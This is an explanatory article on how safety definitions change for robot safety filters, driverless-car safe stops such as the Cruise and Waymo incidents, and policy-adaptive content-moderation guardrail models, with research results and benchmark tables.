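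Newer systems can keep learning after the person steps back. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an agent that learns when to interrupt a robot and what to do instead, while the robot learns its task and a human can take over if needed. It also describes an earlier method that treats the start of a human intervention as a penalty. With that kind of training, if an operator is told about a new definition of failure and begins to intervene because of it, the robot learns the new definition from those interventions.

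### Old dangers in new places

Agents often fail to avoid a danger they have met many times, even when the definition of failure stays the same. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained agents in small grid worlds that each contained one square of lava, then gave them a single attempt at each new grid. Lava always counted as a catastrophe and only the layouts changed, so this was a pure input shift. A standard agent trained on 1,000 grids still walked into lava on unseen ones.

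Two modifications significantly reduced these catastrophes. One added a blocker trained on the agent's own past catastrophes, and the other averaged the estimates of nine separately trained networks. But with more than 100 training grids, agents that used the blocker solved fewer new grids, possibly because it raised too many false alarms.

In CoinRun, a platform game, combining five agents barely helped. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because an agent commits to its mistake when it jumps, several steps before it lands in the lava, whereas in the grids the catastrophe comes one step after the mistake. When the five agents had trained on only 10 levels, their disagreement helped predict a catastrophe one step ahead, but it helped less over ten steps. Disagreement is useful when the layout is unfamiliar, but not when the definition of a catastrophe changes, because the new definition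 doesn't affect how much the agents disagree.

### Learning failures from camera images

A value function accounts for consequences further ahead than a one-step blocker does, but the classical methods need a known model of how the robot moves and a formula for the margin. Nobody has a formula for how close a robot is to spilling a bag of sweets. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) learned both the model and the margin from data. Their world model compresses camera images into a set of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how each action will change it. A classifier trained on labelled images supplies the margin l. Reinforcement learning then approximates the value function V using only the world model's predictions.

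In one simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In a recorded run that ended badly, the classifier reported failure only at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen, while V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. The researchers compared the filter with a safety critic over 50 trials each:

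| Filter | Lifted safely | Red block fell | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent reachability filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

If an operator responds to a changed definition by making the old filter stricter while waiting for a new one, the critic's results suggest that the robot may often fail to finish its task. Halving the critic's threshold cut the old failure by only 6 percentage points and left 70 percent of the attempts unfinished. The extra caution also isn't aimed at the new failure.

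A real robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model learned from 1,300 recorded attempts, including 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets. The filter reduced spills by a badly trained policy from 11 runs in 15 to 4, and three of those four lost a single sweet. It also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's, whose bags were stiffer. Spilling meant the same thing in every test, and Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the world model couldn't predict how the new bags would move.

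They acknowledge that any additional constraint requires a new V. The world model can be kept if it was trained on the newly forbidden outcome and represents it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) states that such a filter can distinguish only what the encoder, which compresses the images, has kept. The 600 deletions with identical features posed the same problem.

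That paper compares three designs, which differ in where the safety labels enter, and this affects how much a redefinition disturbs:

- Engineers can train a safety classifier on top of a frozen world model. A new definition then needs a new classifier and a new V, but the world model remains as it was.
- They can add the safety labels to the world model's own training. The old definition has then helped to decide what the latent state contains, so the world model may need retraining too.
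- They can train a separate encoder on the safety labels alone. A new definition leaves the world model untouched, but the separate encoder has had little reason to keep distinctions that the old labels ignored.

Some filters adjust their caution during use. The one in *When World Models Lie* (2026) becomes more conservative when the world model's predictions turn out to be wrong. This helps when a bag is stiffer than those in training, but not when failure is redefined, because the new definition doesn't make the predictions less accurate.

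### Supplying the definition at run time

One way to avoid retraining is to recompute V while the robot is working. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets a person give a wheeled robot instructions such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". A vision-language model, which connects text with images, finds the area in the camera picture, and the system adds it to the robot's map of failures. The system then updates the old V instead of starting from scratch, because a small change to the map usually alters V in only part of the space. On the real robot, this was the only method of the three tested that avoided both the taped area and the physical obstacles. It took 26 seconds to reach the goal, compared with 18 for a planner that drove through the taped area.

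In a simulated home gym, the update took about 3 seconds. At its top speed of 1 m/s, the robot could travel 3 m in that time while the filter was still using the old definition of failure. When the command came 12 seconds into the run, the robot was already too close to the exercise area to avoid it completely, although the filter still acted to get it out as quickly as possible.

The wording also affected the size of the forbidden area. "Floormat and weights" produced an area 0.83 times the true size, while "exercise station" produced one four times too large. The method also assumes a known model of the robot's motion and a failure that corresponds to a place on the floor. It only adds restrictions to the map, and Santos and colleagues describe no command for lifting one.

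In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) made the definition of failure an input to the filter. The user supplies an image of what must not happen, such as objects lying in one part of a table, and the margin measures how much the current situation differs from that image. During training, the system picks random images from the robot's past recordings and treats each as a possible failure, so it learns one value function, V(s; constraint), that covers many definitions.

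This flexibility reduced accuracy only slightly. For a simulated car, the filter's balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe states equal weight, was 0.942 across 50 different constraints, compared with 0.965 for a filter trained and tested on one fixed constraint. With a real arm sweeping objects across a table, the researchers chose a forbidden region between two regions for which they had trained fixed filters. AnySafe classified the new region as unsafe, but none of the fixed filters did.

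AnySafe can also change how close is too close, as in the braking example. The user provides pairs of images labelled as similar enough to count as the same failure, and the system sets its threshold from them. With forbidden radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, the simulated car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m, without retraining. But the car stayed safe in only 88 to 92 percent of runs that started from positions where safety was possible. The statistical guarantee behind the threshold covers the similarity measure but not errors in V.

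Agrawal and colleagues assume that the world model has seen the constraint image, or something close to it, during training. They also rely on detailed labels to teach the system which situations are similar. In both experiments, those labels came from positions alone. With this filter, a constraint image could therefore mark places that objects must not enter, but it could not show that objects may enter them slowly.

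A written rule can express more than a picture. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a single filter that takes instructions such as "avoid the milk box" along with camera images. In a task where an arm had to move a block past other objects, it hit the named objects in 76 percent of runs without a filter and 46 percent with the single filter. With a separate filter for each object, the rate was 56 percent, a difference of only five runs in 50. In a wiping task, the separate filters did better, at 58 percent against 72 percent for the single filter.

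The single filter responds to which object the rule names. When the researchers drove the arm towards an object that the rule didn't mention, it made contact in 74 percent of runs, compared with 26 percent for the named object. With objects that weren't in the training data, the collision rate for the named object doubled to 52 percent. Tabbara and colleagues note that the filter handles only the types of rule it was trained on, such as avoiding an object or grasping a particular block. A new type of rule, such as "don't put heavy things on fragile ones", would need more training.

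Training any of these filters still requires a way to label failures under the chosen rule. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether vision-language models could label them from single images, using 250 failures and 250 safe scenes. The best of the eleven models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56 percent of the failures and correctly passed 95 percent of the safe scenes. Two models detected no failures. The researchers therefore calculated the margin from object positions in the simulator, which a robot in a real kitchen doesn't have.

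### Benchmarks of everyday harm

The ASIMOV benchmarks test whether models can judge a much wider range of physical harms. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, built the first from edited photographs and reports of injuries treated in US hospitals. A model receives a context and an instruction, and must classify the instruction as undesirable or not. The answer can depend on the robot's job. Grasping a chainsaw to cut a table leg might be right for a robot demolishing a wooden structure, but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table.

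Sermanet and colleagues also generated written rules, which they call constitutions, and placed them in the model's prompt. With the best constitution, the model's judgements matched people's in 84.3 percent of cases. An operator can then change the definition of failure by editing the constitution, without retraining the model. For example, a factory might require robots to freeze when people are near, while a hospital needs them to work close to people. This approach assumes that the model can detect what matters in the scene and apply the new text correctly.

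*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which adds injury videos and images that test whether a model obeys operating limits. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, models understood danger better in text than in video, and none reasoned adequately about the limits of a specific robot's body. Smaller models that can run on the robot also scored below large ones in the cloud. This matters because a safety filter may have only a fraction of a second to act.

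Newer models still make many mistakes on tests of this kind. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested decisions in 1,092 single scenes and 540 longer sequences. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 5.5, made completely correct decisions in 56.1 percent of the scenes and 61.5 percent of the sequences.

An operator couldn't learn from a high score which definition of failure applies in a particular building. Google DeepMind added another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, with its Gemini Robotics 2 release in July 2026. *ARC* argues that this test checks how a model behaves under test conditions but doesn't establish what a specific robot is allowed to do at a specific site.

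## How did a safe stop become a hazard for driverless cars?

A driverless car that can't continue its trip uses a fallback, much like the escape action in a robot's safety filter. Usually the car stops in its lane or at the side of the road. Engineers judge that stop mainly by the risk of a crash, while fire crews, police and regulators also care about what the stopped car is blocking. Some of the best-known failures come from this difference. In others, everybody agreed on what counted as harm, but the car misinterpreted the scene or prioritized the wrong rule.

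### The minimal risk condition

Engineers call a safe stop a minimal risk condition. The term comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard behind the numbered levels of driving automation. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) describes it as the condition a vehicle ends up in after the fallback, meant to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't be completed. In a car with no driver, the software has to reach this condition by itself.

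The condition varies with the vehicle, the road and the fault. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* gives the examples of a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault, which might steer to the hard shoulder, slow down gently and switch on its hazard lights, and a slow urban shuttle with a damaged lidar, which might halt at once. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets requirements for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop within the lane, both of which can leave the car standing in traffic.

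The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) has criticised the term as ambiguous. The SAE definition does not cover who else needs the space where the car stops. If c(x) = 1 means "likely to crash", a stationary car with its hazard lights on scores well both on an empty side street and in front of a fire station.

### Blocking fire crews in San Francisco

In April 2022, a San Francisco fire engine on its way to a fire tried to pass a double-parked rubbish truck by using the oncoming lane. A driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company, stopped in that lane and stayed there, blocking the engine until the truck's driver moved the truck. City officials described the delay in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses driverless taxi services.

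The car gave way to an oncoming emergency vehicle and hit nothing, so it behaved well under the crash definition. But it was an obstruction under the firefighters' definition, and a human driver would probably have reversed out of the way. This is a true definition change because the same stop was good behavior under one definition and a hazard under the other.

Other incidents were errors by anyone's definition. In January 2023, a Cruise car entered a street where firefighters were working and kept moving towards their hoses until the firefighters broke one of its windows. By August 2023, the fire department had collected more than 50 reports that year of driverless cars getting in its way. A count of crashes would have missed most of what the firefighters reported.

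California has since let emergency officials state the rule themselves. The regulations in the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* let local officials declare a temporary zone that driverless cars may not enter. Any driverless car already inside has to leave, so stopping in its lane there would break the order. The street may look the same just before and after officials declare the zone, so a car can comply only if it receives the order as data. The order is therefore a hidden context that someone has arranged to put into x.

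### Cruise's pull-over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Pulling over satisfied the rule that a car should clear the lane after a collision, and the roadside is usually considered a safer place to stop than the middle of a street. But the car dragged a person, which was unacceptable under every definition of harm in force, including Cruise's own. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. This was a perception error, and correcting the definition of harm would not have prevented it. Pulling over was safe only if nobody was under the car, and the software didn't check for this before the car moved.

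The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The DMV said it had learned of the pull-over from another government agency, while Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV the full video. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software so that they would stay put after a crash of this kind. The California State Assembly later listed Cruise as the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator.

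### Waymo cars passing school buses

Waymo's cars often stopped for school buses when they should have, then drove off too soon. Texas law, for example, requires drivers to stay stopped while a school bus displays its stop signals, because children may be crossing.

Waymo's cars also followed a rule against holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Afterwards, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. Waymo gives this explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. The rule had existed before August without causing this behaviour.

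The car satisfied one rule and broke another, and neither rule had changed. Waymo had made a planning error by ranking the two rules wrongly for this situation, and the new predictions exposed it.

Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Media reports prompted the regulator, NHTSA, to open an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's engineers traced the cause while looking into a rise in such events that month. Between 5 and 17 November, they installed a fix that prioritised staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of other vehicles' way. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

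The problem continued after the fix. Austin's school district reported 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo wrote to it on 5 November with reassurances about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

A later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past with the bus's stop arms still out. This is the preliminary account in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car's question was the right one under the law, but the assistant's answer was wrong, so a better definition of harm wouldn't have helped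 here either.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

### Stalled in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across a third of San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point (Fortune, 2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and that slow responses added to the congestion.

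That can happen quickly. Suppose, as an invented example, that the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 30. The queue grows by 10 a minute, so after 20 minutes 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 10 minutes for its answer.

Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) describes how cars stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and how some blocked intersections. Waymo suspended its service until Sunday evening and, according to Smart Cities Dive, told its cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to their depots in waves.

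Waiting at a dark junction for confirmation is a sensible precaution for a single car, but two hundred cars doing it can bring a district to a halt. The rule against obstructing traffic hadn't changed, but the consequences of each stop had, because they depended on how many other cars had also stopped, which a car's own cameras can't show. In this sense the case resembles the deletions that are harmless on a scratch database but disastrous on a live one. The company had also planned poorly and didn't have enough remote staff to meet the demand.

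Waymo announced an update to help its cars cross dark junctions more decisively, and promised better emergency procedures and updated training for first responders. If the cars sent fewer requests for human help, the queues would be shorter, but people would have fewer chances to catch a car's mistake.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway problems became public through recalls, a viral video and finally a ban. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

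The first cause is a perception error and the second is a planning error, like the one with school buses. A car that swerves into a closed lane to avoid a hazard complies with one part of its harm definition but violates another, since the traffic rules already prohibited using that lane.

Waymo restricted its freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles. On 16 June it began installing software that recognises construction zones better, slows the car when it may be in one, and gives these zones more weight relative to other hazards. It also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance, which helps even where a car's sensors miss the signs. Freeway rides resumed on 25 June.

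*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. A video of this circulated widely, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

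Overtaking a slower car is usually acceptable, but not when it is a police car deliberately slowing traffic. The two cases seem similar, but a driver can tell them apart by the patrol cars, so it is more likely that the driverless car failed to recognize the situation.

The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November. In a statement to KQED, reported in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), its spokesperson called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents had continued despite restrictions and corrective actions after 18 May. The ban is the simplest kind of definition change, because a perfectly driven freeway trip that was allowed on 10 November was forbidden two days later. Waymo could comply without retraining anything by removing freeways from its cars' routes, which it did nationwide. *California bans Waymo on freeways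 amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company stressed that the incidents on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One was for closed freeway lanes, a problem for which it had no final remedy. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the other followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions at a junction until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The officer still had authority while out of sight, so here too the definition stayed the same and the car lost track of a fact. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November.

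### What the injury comparison measures

During the same period, Waymo had a strong record on injuries. By its own analysis, which Potter cites, its cars driving with nobody at the wheel were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

That result is compatible with everything above, because the analysis counts only crashes in which someone is hurt. If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, Waymo's cars had 180. The 12 school bus incidents that led to citations caused no collisions, so they don't add to that total, and neither would a hundred times as many if nobody was hit. If someone is hurt because a fire engine arrives late, the injury is attributed to the fire and doesn't appear in the crash data.

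A rate per mile also hides failures in rare situations. A car might drive a million miles, meet 50 stopped school buses and illegally pass five of them. It would fail at one bus in ten, but its rate would be one violation per 200,000 miles. To judge its behaviour around school buses, we would need to divide the violations by the number of buses it met.

The standard of comparison also matters. Five other vehicles passed the same Austin bus on 12 January, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall. A driverless car could pass school buses less often than human drivers do and still break the law every week. A company could also improve its injury record by making its cars stop more readily, but the cars would then block more fire engines.

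Before Waymo returns to California's freeways, the DMV wants proof that the company's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. It hasn't made the return depend on Waymo's injury record.

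## Do content classifiers follow when the rulebook changes?

Waymo could obey the freeway ban by removing freeways from its cars' routes. When a platform changes its content rules, it often can't make a similar edit, because its classifier learned the old rules from thousands of labelled examples. Some newer guardrail models read the rules as text along with each post or image, so the platform can rewrite the text instead of retraining the model. But in tests published in 2026, most models often gave the same verdict whichever rules they received. Training on matched pairs helped a great deal, though not with every kind of rule.

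### A fixed list of harms

Developers train a conventional guardrail model by choosing a list of harm categories and collecting examples. People or other models label each example as safe or as belonging to a category, and the guardrail model learns to reproduce those labels. The lists are short. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 categories for Meta's Llama Guard, nine for LlavaGuard and six for Google's ShieldGemma. An operator can exempt a category in Llama Guard, but changing the structure of the list requires retraining the model.

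Older image classifiers are even narrower, and many detect only nudity or only violence. In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out that such models need costly retraining whenever a new kind of harm appears. Their own model instead accepts a definition of the new category in its prompt.

*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes a model that can follow some rule changes. Each request names the categories to check and sets a threshold between 0 and 1, and the model blocks anything whose estimated probability of being unsafe reaches the threshold. A bank can check for leaked data and fraudulent advice, while a creative-writing site can switch off the political filter. But a threshold only makes a category stricter or looser, so it can't exempt sex education from a ban on sexual content unless the model already gives sex education a lower score than other sexual content.

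Services need different rules because their audiences, purposes and laws differ. A picture of a cannabis leaf may be ordinary merchandise for a licensed shop and unacceptable on a children's health app. Even the benchmarks that researchers use to compare guardrail models disagree about what is harmful. Results on them usually appear as an F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the share of violations caught, here on a scale of 0 to 100. The guardrail model Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label, which operators can count as unsafe in strict mode or safe in loose mode. In Wang and Li's comparison, switching the largest version from strict to loose raised its F1 from 68.9 to 82.8 on one set of English prompts, ToxicChat, and lowered it from 91.4 to 76.0 on another, Aegis. The model was the same in both modes, so much of the difference must come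 from where each benchmark draws the line.

### Meta's new wording in January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, rewrote its hate speech policy and renamed it "Hateful Conduct". The old policy prohibited calling people mentally ill because of a protected characteristic, such as gender identity or sexual orientation. The new policy kept this general prohibition but allowed allegations of mental illness or abnormality based on gender or sexual orientation, citing political and religious debate. Meta also deleted lines that prohibited comparing women to household objects and calling transgender people "it".

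A post calling gay people mentally ill broke the rules on 6 January and was allowed a day later. A classifier trained on the old labels would keep flagging it, and the flag would now be a false alarm.

Meta also announced that it would require higher confidence before its automated systems removed a post. It would use those systems mainly for illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism and fraud, and wait for user reports before acting on lesser ones. A higher threshold would suppress some of an outdated classifier's false alarms, but not the most confident ones, because the classifier's confidence still reflects the old rule.

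### One photograph, two policies

Matched pairs, in which only the policy changes, can test whether a model follows the rules. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) introduces a benchmark built around such pairs, PolicyShiftBench, with 2,000 cases drawn from 265 images and 28 policies. Each policy applies one of seven risk categories, such as privacy or violence, to a particular setting, such as a social network or a medical reference site. In each case the model receives one image and seven policies, one per category, and should block the image if any of them prohibits it. For 262 of the 265 images, the right answer is "block" in some cases and "pass" in others.

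The labels come from applying fixed rules to facts about each image, not from anyone's opinion of whether the image is acceptable. To determine those facts, three vision-language models answered questions about each image, such as whether it shows a legible number plate, and the majority answer counted. In the full collection of 8,973 images, all three agreed on 97.5 percent of the answers.

Suppose a photograph shows a parked car with a readable number plate, but no recognisable face, documents or contact details. Two of the benchmark's privacy policies treat it as follows:

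| Fact | In the photo? | Social Media Sharing | Street View |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable number plate | yes | allowed | prohibited |
| Recognisable face | no | allowed | prohibited |
| Identity or bank card | no | prohibited | prohibited |
| Phone number or address | no | prohibited | prohibited |
| **Verdict** | | **pass** | **block** |

The social network treats number plates as public information. The Street View policy is for a map service that removes anything that could identify a person. If the other six policies allow the photograph, the right answer depends only on which privacy policy is active. The policy text supplies context that a classifier looking only at the image would lack.

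Reviewers judged 95 percent of the labels reasonable. People who answered the questions without seeing the labels got 88 to 90 percent right, so the task is not trivial for humans either.

### High F1 without following the policy

Song and colleagues measure adaptation with a Policy Shift Score. They group the cases by image and risk category, then form every possible pair of cases in each group that have opposite correct answers. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both cases correctly. The score is the share of pairs it gets right in each group, averaged over all groups.

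A model that always gives the same answer for an image scores 0. One that guesses each answer at random would score about 25, because it has a one-in-four chance of getting both right.

| Model | Average F1 | Average Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

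Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general-purpose model, has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but almost no ability to adapt when the policy changes. Half of the cases call for a block, so a model that blocked everything would have a precision of 50, a recall of 100 and an F1 of 66.7. On one half of the benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an F1 of 65.9 and an accuracy of exactly 50 percent, so it was probably blocking nearly everything. Llama Guard 4 made the opposite mistake and missed most violations. On adaptation, both score far below a coin flip because they rarely change their answer when the policy changes.

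Larger models do better, but size alone isn't enough. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 27.4, barely better than random guessing. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview clearly used the policy text but still failed on about half of the flips. Newer models may do better.

### Training on matched pairs

Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard to fix this, in two sizes with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The training data, like the benchmark, store the facts about an image separately from the verdict, so when a policy changes, a program can recompute the labels without anyone looking at the images again.

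The model receives the image and the text of the seven active policies. It outputs "false" if the image is acceptable, or "true" and the number of a violated category.

In the first stage, the model trains on 3,000 such examples. The policies' order, names and numbering vary at random, so the model can't learn, for example, that the third rule is always about drugs. For the 7B model, this randomisation raised the average F1 from 65.7 to 72.9. But it lowered the shift score on unseen policies by 9.7 points, so randomisation alone did not teach the model to follow new policies.

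The second stage uses 1,908 matched pairs. Each pair shows the same image under one policy that blocks it and another that allows it. Let s₁ be the model's score for "block" under the blocking policy, and s₀ its score for "block" under the permissive one. The training penalty for the pair is

max(0, m − (s₁ − s₀)),

where m is the margin by which the two scores should differ. Suppose m = 1 and the model reacts to the number plate with a score of 3 under both policies. The difference is zero, so the penalty is 1. If training moves the scores to 3.6 and 2.4, they differ by 1.2 and the penalty disappears. The model might still block the image in both cases, since this term only compares the scores, so other terms train each answer to be right on its own.

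After the first stage, the 7B model's average F1 was 72.9. Training it on the pairs with the margin term raised this to 76.9, while training on the same pairs without the term lowered it to 59.2. The second stage took only 41 minutes on four GPUs, so it requires little compute for a developer who already has suitable pairs.

### Familiar and held-out policies

Half of the benchmark's cases use 16 policies that PolicyShiftGuard saw in training. The other half use 12 held-out policies.

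| Model | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, held-out | Shift score, familiar | Shift score, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 86.6 | 61.1 | 79.0 | 50.5 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3 | 69.9 | 73.8 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 68.9 | 42.7 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.1 | 78.3 | 45.4 | 55.9 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini had no special training on either set and did slightly better on the held-out one. So the held-out policies don't seem to be harder, and PolicyShiftGuard's accuracy probably fell because those policies were new to it. Matched pairs did help the 7B model with new policies. The second stage raised its held-out shift score from 57.5 to 70.4, but lowered its score on familiar policies from 83.1 to 73.8.

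One policy caused much of the remaining error. It is meant for a page where customers upload proof of identity, so it allows only pictures of identity or bank cards. It blocks the photograph of the parked car because no card is shown, whether or not the number plate is readable. Every privacy policy in PolicyShiftGuard's training had blocked identity cards. The 7B model answered only 15.3 percent of this policy's 150 cases correctly, compared with 92.0 percent for Gemini.

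Those figures imply that about 127 of the model's 301 errors on the held-out set came from that policy. Excluding that policy, PolicyShiftGuard-7B would have been 79.5 percent accurate and Gemini 75.9 percent. The small model adapts well to new combinations of familiar prohibitions but fails badly when a policy reverses the usual logic.

The shift score barely reflects this failure, probably because the held-out set has only one privacy policy and so lacks another under which the right answer would change. An operator would do better to check accuracy on each policy separately.

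### Training on a single rulebook

Piao and colleagues tested what happens to a model that trains on only one policy. Their benchmark, SafeEditBench, contains just over 60 pairs of images. Each pair has a harmful image and a copy in which only the harmful part has been changed, for example from a weapon to a camera. People labelled the images under five policies, L1 to L5. L1 allows everything. Under L5, which prohibits even a couple embracing, 59 percent of the images are unacceptable.

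After supervised training on L1, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL-7B labeled every image "safe". It scored 100 percent accuracy on L1 but an F1 of 0 on each of the other four policies. This is an extreme case, because every L1 label is "safe" and the model could fit them all without using the policy. Training on L5 did less damage. F1 on L5 rose from 70.3 to 84.4, while accuracy on L1 fell from 47.5 to 40.7 percent.

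Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own correct answers, mostly kept results on other policies closer to where they started. The model also learned less this way, and training on L5 raised its F1 there only to 72.9.

Including a policy in each training prompt wasn't enough either. Piao and colleagues designed SafeGuard-VL to adapt to changing policies and trained it using reinforcement learning with policy texts. That version averaged 45.6 on SafeEditBench, below the 48.7 of the model it started from. Adding edited image pairs to the training raised the average to 49.4. On PolicyShiftBench, Song and colleagues measured an F1 of 51.0 for SafeGuard-VL but a shift score of only 4.0. PolicyShiftGuard's advantage seems to come from comparing two policies on the same image. Edited image pairs don't provide that comparison because they change the image and keep the policy the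 same.

### New bans and new permissions

Models are worse at enforcing a new ban than at ceasing to enforce an old one. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail model from the Chinese company Ant Group that handles text and images. In its slow mode, the model checks whether each active rule applies, one at a time. For its training data, the team edited rules, for example by adding an exemption or widening the scope, and then recomputed the right answer for the same content.

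They tested it on 2,000 cases in which the rules sometimes changed the verdict:

| What the active rules do | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, slow mode |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content stays prohibited | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Harmless content stays allowed | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Harmful content becomes allowed | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Harmless content becomes prohibited | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Average | 64.65% | 74.15% |

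SingGuard still missed 43 percent of the newly prohibited content, and was slightly worse than the general-purpose model at allowing what had become acceptable. Part of the gap in performance between new bans and new permissions may come from a general tendency to answer "safe", which is correct whenever the content should be allowed. Operators risk letting a newly recognised harm through even when the prompt includes the rule against it.

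### A real platform's policy

The policies in these benchmarks are short and precise, unlike those of most platforms. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) count 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's. In September 2026 they published a test of general-purpose models on 4,000 Bluesky posts, with the policy in the prompt.

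On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 60, compared with 22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. Bluesky's system flagged no harmless posts but caught only 12 percent of the harmful ones. Gemini caught 67 percent, and 55 percent of the posts it flagged were harmful. Only 2.7 percent of the random posts were harmful, so this comparison depends on about 27 posts. The researchers wrote the reference labels without Bluesky's moderators.

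The models responded to the written policy. Adding detailed rules and exceptions to the bare category descriptions roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25 percent.

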